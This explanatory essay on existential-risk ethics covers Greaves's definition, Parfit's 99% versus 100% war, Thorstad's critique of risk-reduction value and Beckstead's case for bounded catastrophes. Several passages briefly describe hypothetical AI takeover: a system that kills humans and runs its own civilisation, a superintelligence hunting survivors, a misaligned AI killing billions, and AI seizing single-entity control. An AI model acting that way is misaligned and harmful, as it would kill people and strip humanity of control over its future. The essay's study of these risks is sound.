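# How treating a risk as human extinction or as a recoverable catastrophe changes priorities, spending and action

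## What counts as a total end and what counts as a bounded catastrophe

People who study the gravest dangers to humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence, disagree about which outcome is most important to prevent. Some focus on a total end, an event that leaves no humans alive and so makes recovery impossible. Others worry as much or more about bounded catastrophes, which kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors who may rebuild. The choice affects how much prevention is worth, which hazards come first, and what a government or donor should pay for.

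For example, if an engineered virus would kill everyone, plans for the aftermath are worthless because nobody would be left to carry them out. Money should go to preventing the virus's release or to making sure that some people escape infection, perhaps in a sealed refuge with a few hundred people and several years of food. If those people survive, the outcome is a catastrophe rather than extinction.

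Now suppose that the same virus kills a third of humanity, more than 2.5 billion people. The refuge hardly matters, since billions survive without it. The priorities are to limit the number of deaths from the virus and to keep enough farmers, nurses and power-station crews working to prevent further deaths from hunger and cold. A planner would buy vaccines, protective equipment and food reserves. Secure laboratories and early detection help in both cases, but a planner who can't afford everything has to choose between the refuge and supplies such as respirators.

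### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves refines the idea of human extinction to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She specifies premature extinction because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than *Homo sapiens* because our species could evolve into another, or give way to intelligent and sentient beings of its own making, without any great loss from an impartial point of view. Her definition covers life that began on Earth, wherever it now lives, because humanity would survive the death of everyone on Earth if people had already built good lives on other planets.

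Human extinction is different from the extinction of Earth-originating intelligence. Human extinction means that nobody of the human lineage remains, including evolved descendants and (if such things are possible) human minds running on computers. The extinction of Earth-originating intelligence means the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI successors. An AI system that killed every human and then ran its own civilisation would cause a total end for humanity, but Earth-originating intelligence would continue. It would also continue if another animal evolved high intelligence after humans had gone.

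The definition of extinction matters a good deal for AI, because two people can both claim to work on extinction and have quite different projects. Someone who wanted only to keep Earth-originating intelligence in existence would have little reason to work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because plenty of intelligence would remain after an AI takeover. Most alignment work is about who controls the future and how good that future is.

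Researchers also fear outcomes that fit neither kind of extinction. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. The wider category is usually called existential catastrophe, which means the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives. The totalitarian regime is also an example of lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that persists indefinitely once established.

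Greaves takes as her main examples the definitions by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, which both refer to lost "potential". She thinks the word raises a difficulty, because if potential means the best future that remains possible, hardly anything destroys it. She imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover clearly seems to be an existential catastrophe.

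Her own definition therefore uses expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. She adds that the loss must be permanent, which excludes a short burst of enormous suffering followed by a return to normal.

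To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future has an expected value of 100. Under the dictatorship, suppose life is worth nothing on balance unless people escape, which has a 1% chance of happening. Expected value falls to about 1, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. In the pandemic that kills a third of humanity, suppose the survivors have a 98% chance of full recovery. The deaths are appalling but small against the sum of all future lives, so expected value falls to about 98. The pandemic is not an existential catastrophe, but it carries a 2% risk of one. This 2% is the non-recovery probability (q), the chance that a bounded catastrophe leads to a permanent loss of long-term potential. Nick Beckstead considered that possibility when he sorted catastrophes into two levels.

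If q rises to 60%, the same pandemic meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Whether a disaster with survivors counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on a forecast about recovery and on a cut-off that Greaves admits is somewhat arbitrary. People who agree on the death toll of a nuclear war can still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

The definition also needs a causal reading of "if C". Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly unshakeable, whose subjects later find this out. Their discovery is strong evidence that the future is bleak, but it does not make the future any bleaker. To avoid counting such a discovery as a catastrophe, she considers what C would cause rather than what one should believe on learning of C.

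Not everyone accepts extinction as the yardstick. People who give little weight to lives that never begin, or who think relieving suffering matters far more than creating happiness, may doubt that extinction would be very bad. Greaves grants that her approach would pick out the wrong events for them, though she expects them to still fear permanent tyranny. The philosopher Derek Parfit famously compared how bad extinction would be with how bad it would be if a disaster killed nearly everyone.

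Writers use "global catastrophe" more loosely. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a 2014 post by Alexander Berger for the grantmaker then known as the Open Philanthropy Project, applied "global catastrophic risk" to anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to human extinction. This definition covers both total ends and bounded catastrophes, so choosing to work on "global catastrophic risks" does not commit a funder to either one.

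Collapse means the breakdown, across much of the world, of the industry, trade and government that keep today's population alive. People often fear that a bounded catastrophe would cause collapse, but a disaster can kill a great many people without doing so. Recovery is harder to define. It may mean that the population returns to its old size, that industry does, or that humanity regains prospects as good as those it had before. Only the recovery of prospects determines whether a catastrophe was existential, because a society could rebuild its cities and power grids under institutions that permanently rule out a good future.

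Five cases show how the categories cross.

| Case | Total end or bounded catastrophe? | Does Earth-originating intelligence end? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills all humans | Total end | Yes, unless another species later evolves high intelligence | Yes, barring a worthy successor |
| A nuclear war leaves survivors | Bounded catastrophe | No | Only if the survivors never regain their prospects |
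| A tyranny rules the world permanently | Neither, if it comes to power without mass death | No | Yes, if most lives under it go badly |
| An AI takeover leaves some humans alive | Bounded catastrophe if it kills a large share of humanity; otherwise neither | No | Yes, if humans lose control for good and the AI's future has little value |
| A severe pandemic kills a third of humanity | Bounded catastrophe | No | Only if the survivors never regain their prospects |

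The tyranny row is hard to classify because a tyranny may kill few people and still deprive humanity of nearly everything. Counting the dead or the survivors therefore won't show how much was lost.

### Framing and forecast

A framing is a choice about which outcome an argument rests on. People who use a total-end framing argue and plan as if the outcome to avoid were the death of everyone, while those who use a bounded framing focus on a disaster with survivors. A forecast is a claim about how likely an outcome is. People often confuse framings with forecasts, partly because many of those who talk most about extinction think it likely.

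The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) repeated the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim combines a total-end framing with a very confident forecast, conditional on the machine being built. A reader could put the chance at 2% instead and still think that extinction is the outcome to plan around. Another could share MIRI's fears but campaign about cyberattacks and failing power grids because they think officials find those easier to act on.

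Holden Karnofsky favoured work on risks from AI more strongly than Berger did. In a note he added to Berger's post, he agreed that there were reasons to think little useful preparation was possible at the time, but held that the stakes justified the work even if it had a fairly low probability of having any effect.

Objections are easier to judge when framing and forecast are kept separate. Someone who objects that extinction is very unlikely is disputing a forecast. That doesn't refute a total-end framing if the loss would be large enough to outweigh the low odds. Others object that survivable disasters deserve more attention than they get. They are disputing a framing, and no estimate of the chance of extinction can by itself prove them wrong.

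The framing decides which forecast a planner needs. Berger cited a 2010 US National Research Council report on asteroids that put the annual chance of an impact as large as the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and the chance of an impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000. The second is about 140 times as likely. Two people who accept both figures can appear to disagree about the astronomy if each quotes a different one.

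### Choosing what to work on

Funders in this field commonly compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving (2025), the present name of Open Philanthropy, defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness concerns how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and tractability how much further progress such money can bring. One common way to make the three precise is to multiply them:

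good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The formula is attractive because the units cancel. An extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a big one, so a neglected problem scores higher, other things being equal. In practice, nobody can estimate these factors with any confidence for a catastrophe that has never happened. Coefficient Giving treats the three criteria as rough proxies for cost-effectiveness, and says it finds formal calculation less informative for individual grants meant to, for instance, reduce the chance of catastrophic bioterrorism.

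The framing most obviously affects how important a risk is judged to be. Berger judged that natural catastrophes are so rare that they kill few people in an average year, perhaps hundreds or thousands. He argued that global catastrophic risks were important because of new technologies and the moral weight of future generations. Framing a risk as a total end makes those generations central to assessing its importance.

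Whether a risk counts as a total end or a bounded catastrophe can also affect how neglected and how tractable it seems. Berger reported that the US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, while he knew of only one American foundation then active in the area. A planner worried about ordinary pandemics may call that a well-funded field. A planner worried about a pathogen that could kill everybody should count only the spending that would help against it, which is surely a smaller sum. Berger rated the whole category lower on tractability because humanity has little practice with these threats and a donor would struggle to know whether the money was making any difference. The problem is worst for total ends, because nobody can ever study a past case.

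A funder who has picked a problem must still decide how to tackle it. Direct work lowers the risk itself. From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI mainly did direct work, in the form of technical research on how to build very capable AI without catastrophic results. Building disaster shelters, an option Beckstead investigated for Berger's organisation, is also direct work. Shelters provide resilience too, which is survivors' capacity to stay alive and rebuild once a catastrophe has become global.

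Advocacy lowers a risk by changing what the public, governments or companies do. Examples include MIRI's later campaign for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, and the free textbook and course on nuclear weapons that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released in 2026. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, the centre's director, S. M. Amadae, says she wants citizens to understand the weapons and demand action from their representatives. Advocacy and direct work can overlap. For example, MIRI's governance staff research how to verify a halt in AI development, but their work lowers no risk until a government acts on it.

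### The organisations behind the debate

Four organisations have done much to shape this discussion. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024 after a long dispute with the university's Faculty of Philosophy. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits it with the concept of existential risk, though the institute's own list of papers marks Bostrom's 2002 article on the subject as older than the institute. MIRI, which is still active, has argued for a global halt to frontier AI since it changed strategy in 2024, according to its *Announcing* (2026). Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, has directed over $4 billion from its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, to causes that include AI safety, biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare. The Cambridge Centre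 for the Study of Existential Risk, also still active, is one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Its stated remit is risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse, which covers both framings. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names Open Philanthropy among its largest donors, along with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organisations would be.

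## How much worse it is to lose everyone than nearly everyone

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Almost everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would find the gap between peace and the 99% war greater than the gap between the two wars, a guess that psychologists have since tested. He believed those people were badly wrong, and that the gap between losing 99% and losing everyone is "very much greater".

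His reason was that humanity may have so much time left. The Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were compressed into a day, its history so far would take up a fraction of a second.

The comparison is easier to argue about with numbers in it. Of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million alive. Killing those 80 million as well adds 0.08 billion deaths, and it also destroys the future that they and their descendants would have had. Let F be the value of that future, measured in lives. Parfit's ranking is correct if

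0.08 billion + F > 7.92 billion

which means that F has to be worth more than 7.84 billion lives. This counts a life that never begins as one unit, the same as a death. It also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild, so that only the 100% war destroys F.

Only one extra century at today's population would be needed to meet this threshold, because if people live for about a hundred years, a world of 8 billion produces 8 billion lives a century. Anyone who rejects Parfit's ranking has to deny that those lives count or that they are likely to happen. Most philosophical objections have been to the idea that they count, but David Thorstad has more recently questioned how many of them we should expect.

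### What the lost future is worth

Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, so an extra happy life improves the world whoever lives it. For a totalist, F is the sum of the wellbeing in every future life. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime, and Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with his ranking.

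That sum could be enormous. Nick Bostrom's 2013 estimate assumes that Earth has a population of a billion for another billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes 10 million billion lives (10¹⁶), more than a million times what Parfit's claim requires. Even someone who gave a life that never begins a millionth of the weight of a death would then have to agree with Parfit. Bostrom also uses this kind of arithmetic to support his proposal to put reducing existential risk above other aims. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticizes Bostrom's estimate.

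In a 1982 review of Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, an influential book about nuclear war, the philosopher Jeff McMahan described an awkward consequence of judging extinction by the future lives it prevents. Suppose humanity could double the number of people who will ever live by settling a second planet. Staying on Earth would prevent about as many lives as extinction would. If extinction is terrible because it prevents those lives, then staying is just as terrible. McMahan, writing in the London Review of Books, doubted that Schell would accept this, and I doubt many readers would either.

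One repair is to cap the good that extra people can add within any one period, while leaving the number of periods open. A second planet would then add little but another thousand years would add a lot, which is closer to what Schell seems to have wanted. Parfit explored such caps and found that they create a worse problem, because nobody can plausibly cap the badness of suffering. Even with only one wretched life for every ten billion good ones, the suffering in a large enough population would outweigh the happiness, and the world would be better empty. He called this the Absurd Conclusion. Without any cap, though, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than ten billion people with superb lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. He admitted that he had found no theory that avoided both.

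Da Silva (2015) points out in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that totalists also have to accept that a large enough benefit to people alive now could compensate for extinction. How much this matters depends on F. If F is 10¹⁶ lives, each of 8 billion people would have to gain the equivalent of 1.25 million lifetimes, which is hard to take seriously. If F is only 32 billion lives, the equivalent of four extra lifetimes each would be enough.

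Parfit expected support from a second group, who see little value in the sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. For them F consists of achievements, and the greatest achievements are probably still to come. McMahan's second planet isn't a problem for them, since twice as many people need not produce better science. But they have to say how to weigh achievement against wellbeing when the two conflict, for instance if a small, brilliant civilisation would be less happy overall than a large, dull one. James Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), argues that every view which counts some further value besides the welfare of future people faces such conflicts and can't plausibly resolve them. He concludes that the reasons to prevent extinction come from the welfare of future lives alone.

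Other philosophers deny that creating happy people does any good. Jan Narveson defended this position in the 1970s. T. M. Scanlon, Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reach a similar conclusion by arguing that people can't have an interest in being brought into existence, so nobody wrongs them by failing to create them (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*). If future lives add nothing and extinction brings no other loss beyond the deaths themselves, F is zero. The gap between peace and the 99% war is then 99 times the gap between the 99% war and extinction. Frick and Finneron-Burns still think that causing extinction would be wrong for other reasons.

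The best reply to this position is that most people who see no value in creating a happy person still think it bad to create someone whose life is nothing but suffering. Any realistic future will contain some lives like that. If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count against the future, F is negative, and the death of the last 80 million people prevents more harm than good once enough generations are included. Few who hold the view want to accept that conclusion. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that they needn't, because this asymmetry between happiness and misery does not support the view that people should stop having children. Beard and Kaczmarek instead dispute the starting point, seeing nothing in Frick's or Finneron-Burns's moral theories that rules out a claim to be brought into existence.

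### When only the manner of extinction matters

Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong only because of what happens to people who exist. She uses Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, so the only grounds for objecting are the pain, early death and psychological trauma of the living. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered for it, this account would give no reason to object.

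The 100% war would still be worse than the 99% war by slightly more than 80 million deaths, because the last people would know that no one would come after them. Schell wrote at length about how that knowledge would blight love, marriage and art. But to vindicate Parfit's ranking, the despair would have to be as bad as another 7.84 billion deaths. McMahan replies that other events could blight people's lives just as badly without being as dreadful as extinction, so the effects on the living can't fully explain why extinction is so bad. His reply is persuasive to people who already feel that extinction is uniquely bad, but others can answer that this feeling is what is in dispute.

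In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) argues that how humanity goes extinct deserves more attention, though he doesn't claim that nothing else matters. He separates the value of being extinct from the value of the process that leads there. He judges the process by how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone designed the outcome, whether the decision was legitimate, and whether it can be reversed. His ten scenarios range from a misaligned AI system that kills billions in agony to a planned hibernation in which everyone sleeps for a hundred thousand years to outlast a pandemic. In another, a small group releases a gas that kills everyone instantly and painlessly, without the consent of anyone outside the group. Akova concludes that researchers should put more resources into preventing the worse kinds of extinction, and that stopping an extinction that people had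 freely chosen would be paternalistic.

This has little bearing on Parfit's comparison, in which the war kills people in much the same way whether it kills 99% of them or everyone. It matters more when a planner must choose between two ways humanity could die out. Even then, Akova's claim that the process can radically alter the total depends on F. The difference between 8 billion painful deaths and 8 billion painless ones is tiny next to 10¹⁶ lost lives, but it is nearly all that matters to someone who puts F near zero.

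### Why high risk doesn't make prevention more valuable

Parfit's argument makes extinction sound so bad that almost any reduction in its probability must be worth having. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow, even for a totalist. He starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

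v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures the value of this century, v, and also a future that looks just as it did before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Added together, these come to v/r. The gain is

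fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is high or low:

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Gain from a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | 1,000v | 0.1v |

When the risk is high, a 10% cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is then likely to die out soon afterwards anyway. If v is 8 billion lives, the cut is worth 800 million lives, which is still a large gain. But the gain can never exceed v, and few projects could cut the world's extinction risk by a tenth. Thorstad considers one that cuts it by a trillionth. With the same v, that project would be worth less than a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

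He then tries to recover the astronomical values by changing the assumptions. Measuring the cut in percentage points makes the problem worse for people who think the risk is high, because going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v. Letting the value of each century grow helps more. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut is worth 49,950v at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5v at a risk of 20%. If each century's value stays constant, even a project that cut a 20% risk by 10% in every future century would gain only five-ninths of v.

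Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. Thorstad shows in his paper on moral mathematics that humanity would need an extinction risk of less than about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long. But many people who warn about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

The correction also changes cost estimates. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. When he also assumes that the project reduces risk only in the present century, it rises to between $250 and $1,000. His benchmark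 for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

Parfit's ranking still holds in the Simple Model unless the risk is above about 50% a century. With v at 8 billion lives, any lower risk puts F above the 7.84 billion that the ranking requires. At 20%, F is 32 billion lives, and extinction is still about five times as bad as the 99% war. Thorstad undermines the further inference that, because extinction is much worse, a small reduction in its probability is worth more than almost anything else.

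### The time of perils

An obvious weakness of the Simple Model is that it assumes the risk never changes. Carl Sagan suggested that a young technological civilisation passes through a time of perils, when it can destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control that power. If it survives, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad thinks this idea is the best way to reconcile a high risk today with an astronomical value for reducing it.

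Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.1% in every later century. The safe future after the next century is worth 999v. If humanity survives this century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next and reaching that future, which makes the later centuries worth 0.8 × (v + 999v), or 800v. With this century's own value, the total is 801v. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of survival and is worth about 16v, or 160 times as much as in the Simple Model. (Thorstad's text gives 160v, but his formula and table both give 16v.) If the later risk falls to 0.01% instead, the same cut is worth about 160v.

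If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, higher risk now also makes prevention more valuable, as most people would expect, but this stops being true if the period is much longer. With a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 2.8v if the period lasts ten centuries and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death. It makes sense for someone in danger for a weekend to spend a great deal on surviving, but someone in danger for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time.

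The argument therefore depends on whether the risk will fall soon and by a large amount. Sagan and Ord expect humanity to grow wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by the required amount. Unity, for example, would lead governments to care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But a government that already cares about 5% of the world's people could come to treat extinction as at most twenty times as important as it does now. For India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the limit is below seven. The risk itself would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% to 0.1%.

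Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, producing consumer goods raises risk and producing safety lowers it. Under a range of assumptions, a society that allocates its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. First, the people most worried about extinction blame new technology, not consumption, and technology built for safety can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Second, societies don't allocate resources optimally. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

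Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. An engineered disease or a hostile AI system might still reach a colony on Mars. Distance would better protect settlements around other stars, but only after many millennia, which is far too late to make the dangerous period short.

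Thorstad does not answer the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, because many people who think the risk is high think so mainly because of AI, and some of them expect AI to bring lasting safety if it goes well.

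His objections show only that nobody has proved the risk will fall, and expected-value reasoning doesn't require proof. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the version in which the risk falls to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, and a 90% chance to the Simple Model. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v, which is 17 times the Simple Model's figure of 0.1v. To keep the value close to 0.1v, a sceptic would have to be confident that no such fall is coming. But 1.7v is still far below the numbers that Bostrom's estimate suggests.

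### The size of the premium

The total-end premium is the number of times worse it is to lose everyone than to lose 99%. If w is the weight given to a life that never begins, compared with a death, and F is in billions of lives, the premium is

(8 + wF) ÷ 7.92

At w = 0 it is 1.01, however long the future might be. At other weights it depends heavily on the risk in later centuries:

| Risk of extinction | F (billions of lives) | Premium if w = 1 | Premium if w = 0.1 |
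|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 32 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 20% in this century and the next, then 0.1% | 6,400 | 809 | 82 |
| 0.1% in every century | 7,992 | 1,010 | 102 |

The premium therefore depends on a moral judgement about people who don't yet exist and a forecast about future centuries. Better knowledge of nuclear weapons would settle neither. Two planners who agree on the death toll of every possible war could still differ several hundredfold on how much worse it would be if nobody survived. If the survivors of the 99% war might never rebuild, part of F counts toward that war's losses too, and the premium shrinks.

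## How a catastrophe with survivors can still cause a permanent loss

Parfit's comparison changes if the survivors of the 99% war might never rebuild. Suppose this happens with probability q, the non-recovery probability, and costs humanity the whole of its future, F. The 99% war then costs 7.92 billion lives plus qF, and the total-end premium becomes

(8 + F) ÷ (7.92 + qF)

with F in billions of lives and every future life counted in full. At F = 6,400, the figure for a dangerous period of two centuries, the premium is 809 if recovery is certain. It falls to about 47 if q is 2%, and to about 10 if q is 10%. Even an endless future can't push it above 1/q. Anyone who expects one such war in fifty to end in permanent loss has to accept that extinction is at most fifty times as bad, which matters a great deal if disasters with survivors are more than fifty times as likely.

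### Beckstead's two levels

Nick Beckstead made this case in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, published in 2015 by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was explaining why the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell, worked on disasters that would leave survivors. He accepted his opponents' main premise, that what matters most is whether civilisation eventually realises a large part of its potential.

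He sorted catastrophes into two levels, each defined as a continuous chain of events. In a Level 1 event, such as an extreme pandemic, hundreds of millions of people die. A Level 2 event ends in human extinction, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everybody. The threshold for Level 1 is lower than most people's idea of a bounded catastrophe, since 400 million deaths would be 5% of the people now alive.

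People with a Level 2 focus think that anyone who cares about the long term should work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. Beckstead associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, had argued that enough people in stocked bunkers would survive a nuclear war or a supervirus to preserve the species, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. *Is existential risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* points out that the usual argument for putting extinction first assumes that its effects on welfare are permanent and those of lesser catastrophes are not.

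Beckstead preferred a dual focus, working on both levels, because Level 1 events also threaten the long-term future. He thought Level 1 events were much more likely than Level 2 events for every hazard he knew of, except possibly advanced AI, and that civilisation might not fully recover from one. He multiplied the probability of a Level 1 event by the probability that civilisation would not fully recover, and guessed that the total long-term risk from these events was roughly comparable to the risk from direct extinction.

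### The break-even point

Beckstead's argument is easier to test as a formula, though he didn't write one. Let e be the chance that a hazard directly kills everyone, and c the chance that it causes a bounded catastrophe over the same period. If extinction and non-recovery both cost humanity its whole future, then

long-term loss = e + c × q

The two terms are equal when q = e/c. If a hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of causing a bounded catastrophe, they are equal when q is 2%.

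| Non-recovery probability (q) | Loss through bounded catastrophes (c × q) | Size relative to direct extinction (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.001% | One-hundredth |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | One-twentieth |
| 1% | 0.05% | Half |
| 2% | 0.1% | Equal |
| 10% | 0.5% | Five times |

Beckstead gave no figure for q and guessed only that recovery was "significantly more likely than not", which fits every row of the table. The formula explains his exception for AI. If a hazard is as likely to kill everyone as to cause a lesser catastrophe, e/c is 1, and the second term can match the first only if survivors never recover.

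A planner can't choose c and q separately, because both depend on which events count as catastrophes. If the definition includes every event that kills a few hundred million people, c is large, but humanity would almost certainly recover from many of those events. Restricting the definition to events that kill 90% of humanity raises q and makes c much smaller. Combining c from the broad definition with q from the narrow one would exaggerate the total.

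### Routes to a permanent loss

Beckstead's general reason for doubting recovery was that nobody fully understands why science, living standards and political freedom have advanced so fast in the last few centuries. He asked historians whether this progress was bound to happen. David Christian thought that industrialisation in some form was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations, though he warned that most historians distrust such claims. Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would have developed antibiotics or computers. Survivors would probably industrialise again if Christian is right, but if Mokyr is right they would have to preserve or recreate that culture.

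Ignorance about the causes of progress is a good reason not to set q at zero, but it doesn't justify choosing 2% over 0.02%. At 0.02%, the dual focus is much less appealing, so the case for it needs specific ways in which a catastrophe with survivors could cause a permanent loss. Beckstead's GiveWell post describes several.

Scientific progress might stall for long enough that another disaster drives humanity extinct. Research depends on experienced scientists who pass on unwritten skills, students able to learn them, and institutions that pay for the work. These people and institutions are concentrated in a fairly small number of places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could halt science for decades or return it to its pre-industrial pace. People can keep using and spreading old weapons without inventing new ones, so the danger could last as long as the stall.

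How dangerous a stall is depends mostly on the leftover weapons. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for natural existential risks, a thousand-year stall adds only about 0.1% existential risk. If leftover weapons create a 1% risk per century, the same stall adds almost 10%.

A long stall could also use up what survivors need to rebuild. They might burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding a substitute, and climate change could build up for centuries with no technology to stop it. Or scientific culture might never return. Humanity would then survive but never develop technologies such as those needed to settle other planets.

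A catastrophe could also cause a permanent loss without a stall. If it weakened open societies relative to authoritarian ones, an authoritarian regime with the influence the United States has today could spread its values worldwide, perhaps permanently. A catastrophe could also reverse the long decline in war between states. Beckstead noted that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and a similar programme with later technology could cause a Level 2 event.

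Lastly, people living in a poorer and more violent world might make worse decisions about powerful technologies. Beckstead worried about geoengineering, genetic enhancement and, above all, advanced AI. He wanted capable scientists in open societies to develop advanced AI, rather than less careful ones working for a dictator. Evidence that economies recover quickly does little to rule out these political routes to permanent loss, because a country can restore its factories in twenty years and still have a worse government.

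A catastrophe might also improve humanity's prospects, so q should be a net figure. Survivors might take the disaster as a warning and prepare for worse ones. It might also delay dangerous technology by more than it delays social progress, so that civilisation would be wiser by the time it faced that technology. Beckstead doubted this, because a catastrophe could damage the sources of both technological and social progress, and because people find it easier to prepare for a technology when it is close. He admitted that he couldn't formally justify his judgement that the harms outweigh the benefits.

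### What past disasters reveal

Few past events are comparable. According to estimates Beckstead collected, the Black Death killed 17% to 45% of the world's people in the 1340s. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 3% to 5%, the First World War 1% to 4%, and the Second World War 2% to 4%. None of them obviously stopped civilisation from advancing.

The Black Death is the only past catastrophe large enough to be a close match, but it came before the period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. In the comments, Colin Rust pointed out that historians often credit it with helping the survivors in Western Europe, where wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that the modern world may work too differently for this to be reassuring. The plague left surviving peasants with more of the land they needed, but a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and imported parts, which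 would become scarcer if the people who provide them died.

The twentieth-century disasters struck industrial societies, but each killed at most 5% of humanity. Rust found the First World War less reassuring because it arguably helped to cause or worsen both the influenza pandemic and the next world war. If disasters tend to come in clusters, q for the first one should include the harm from those that follow.

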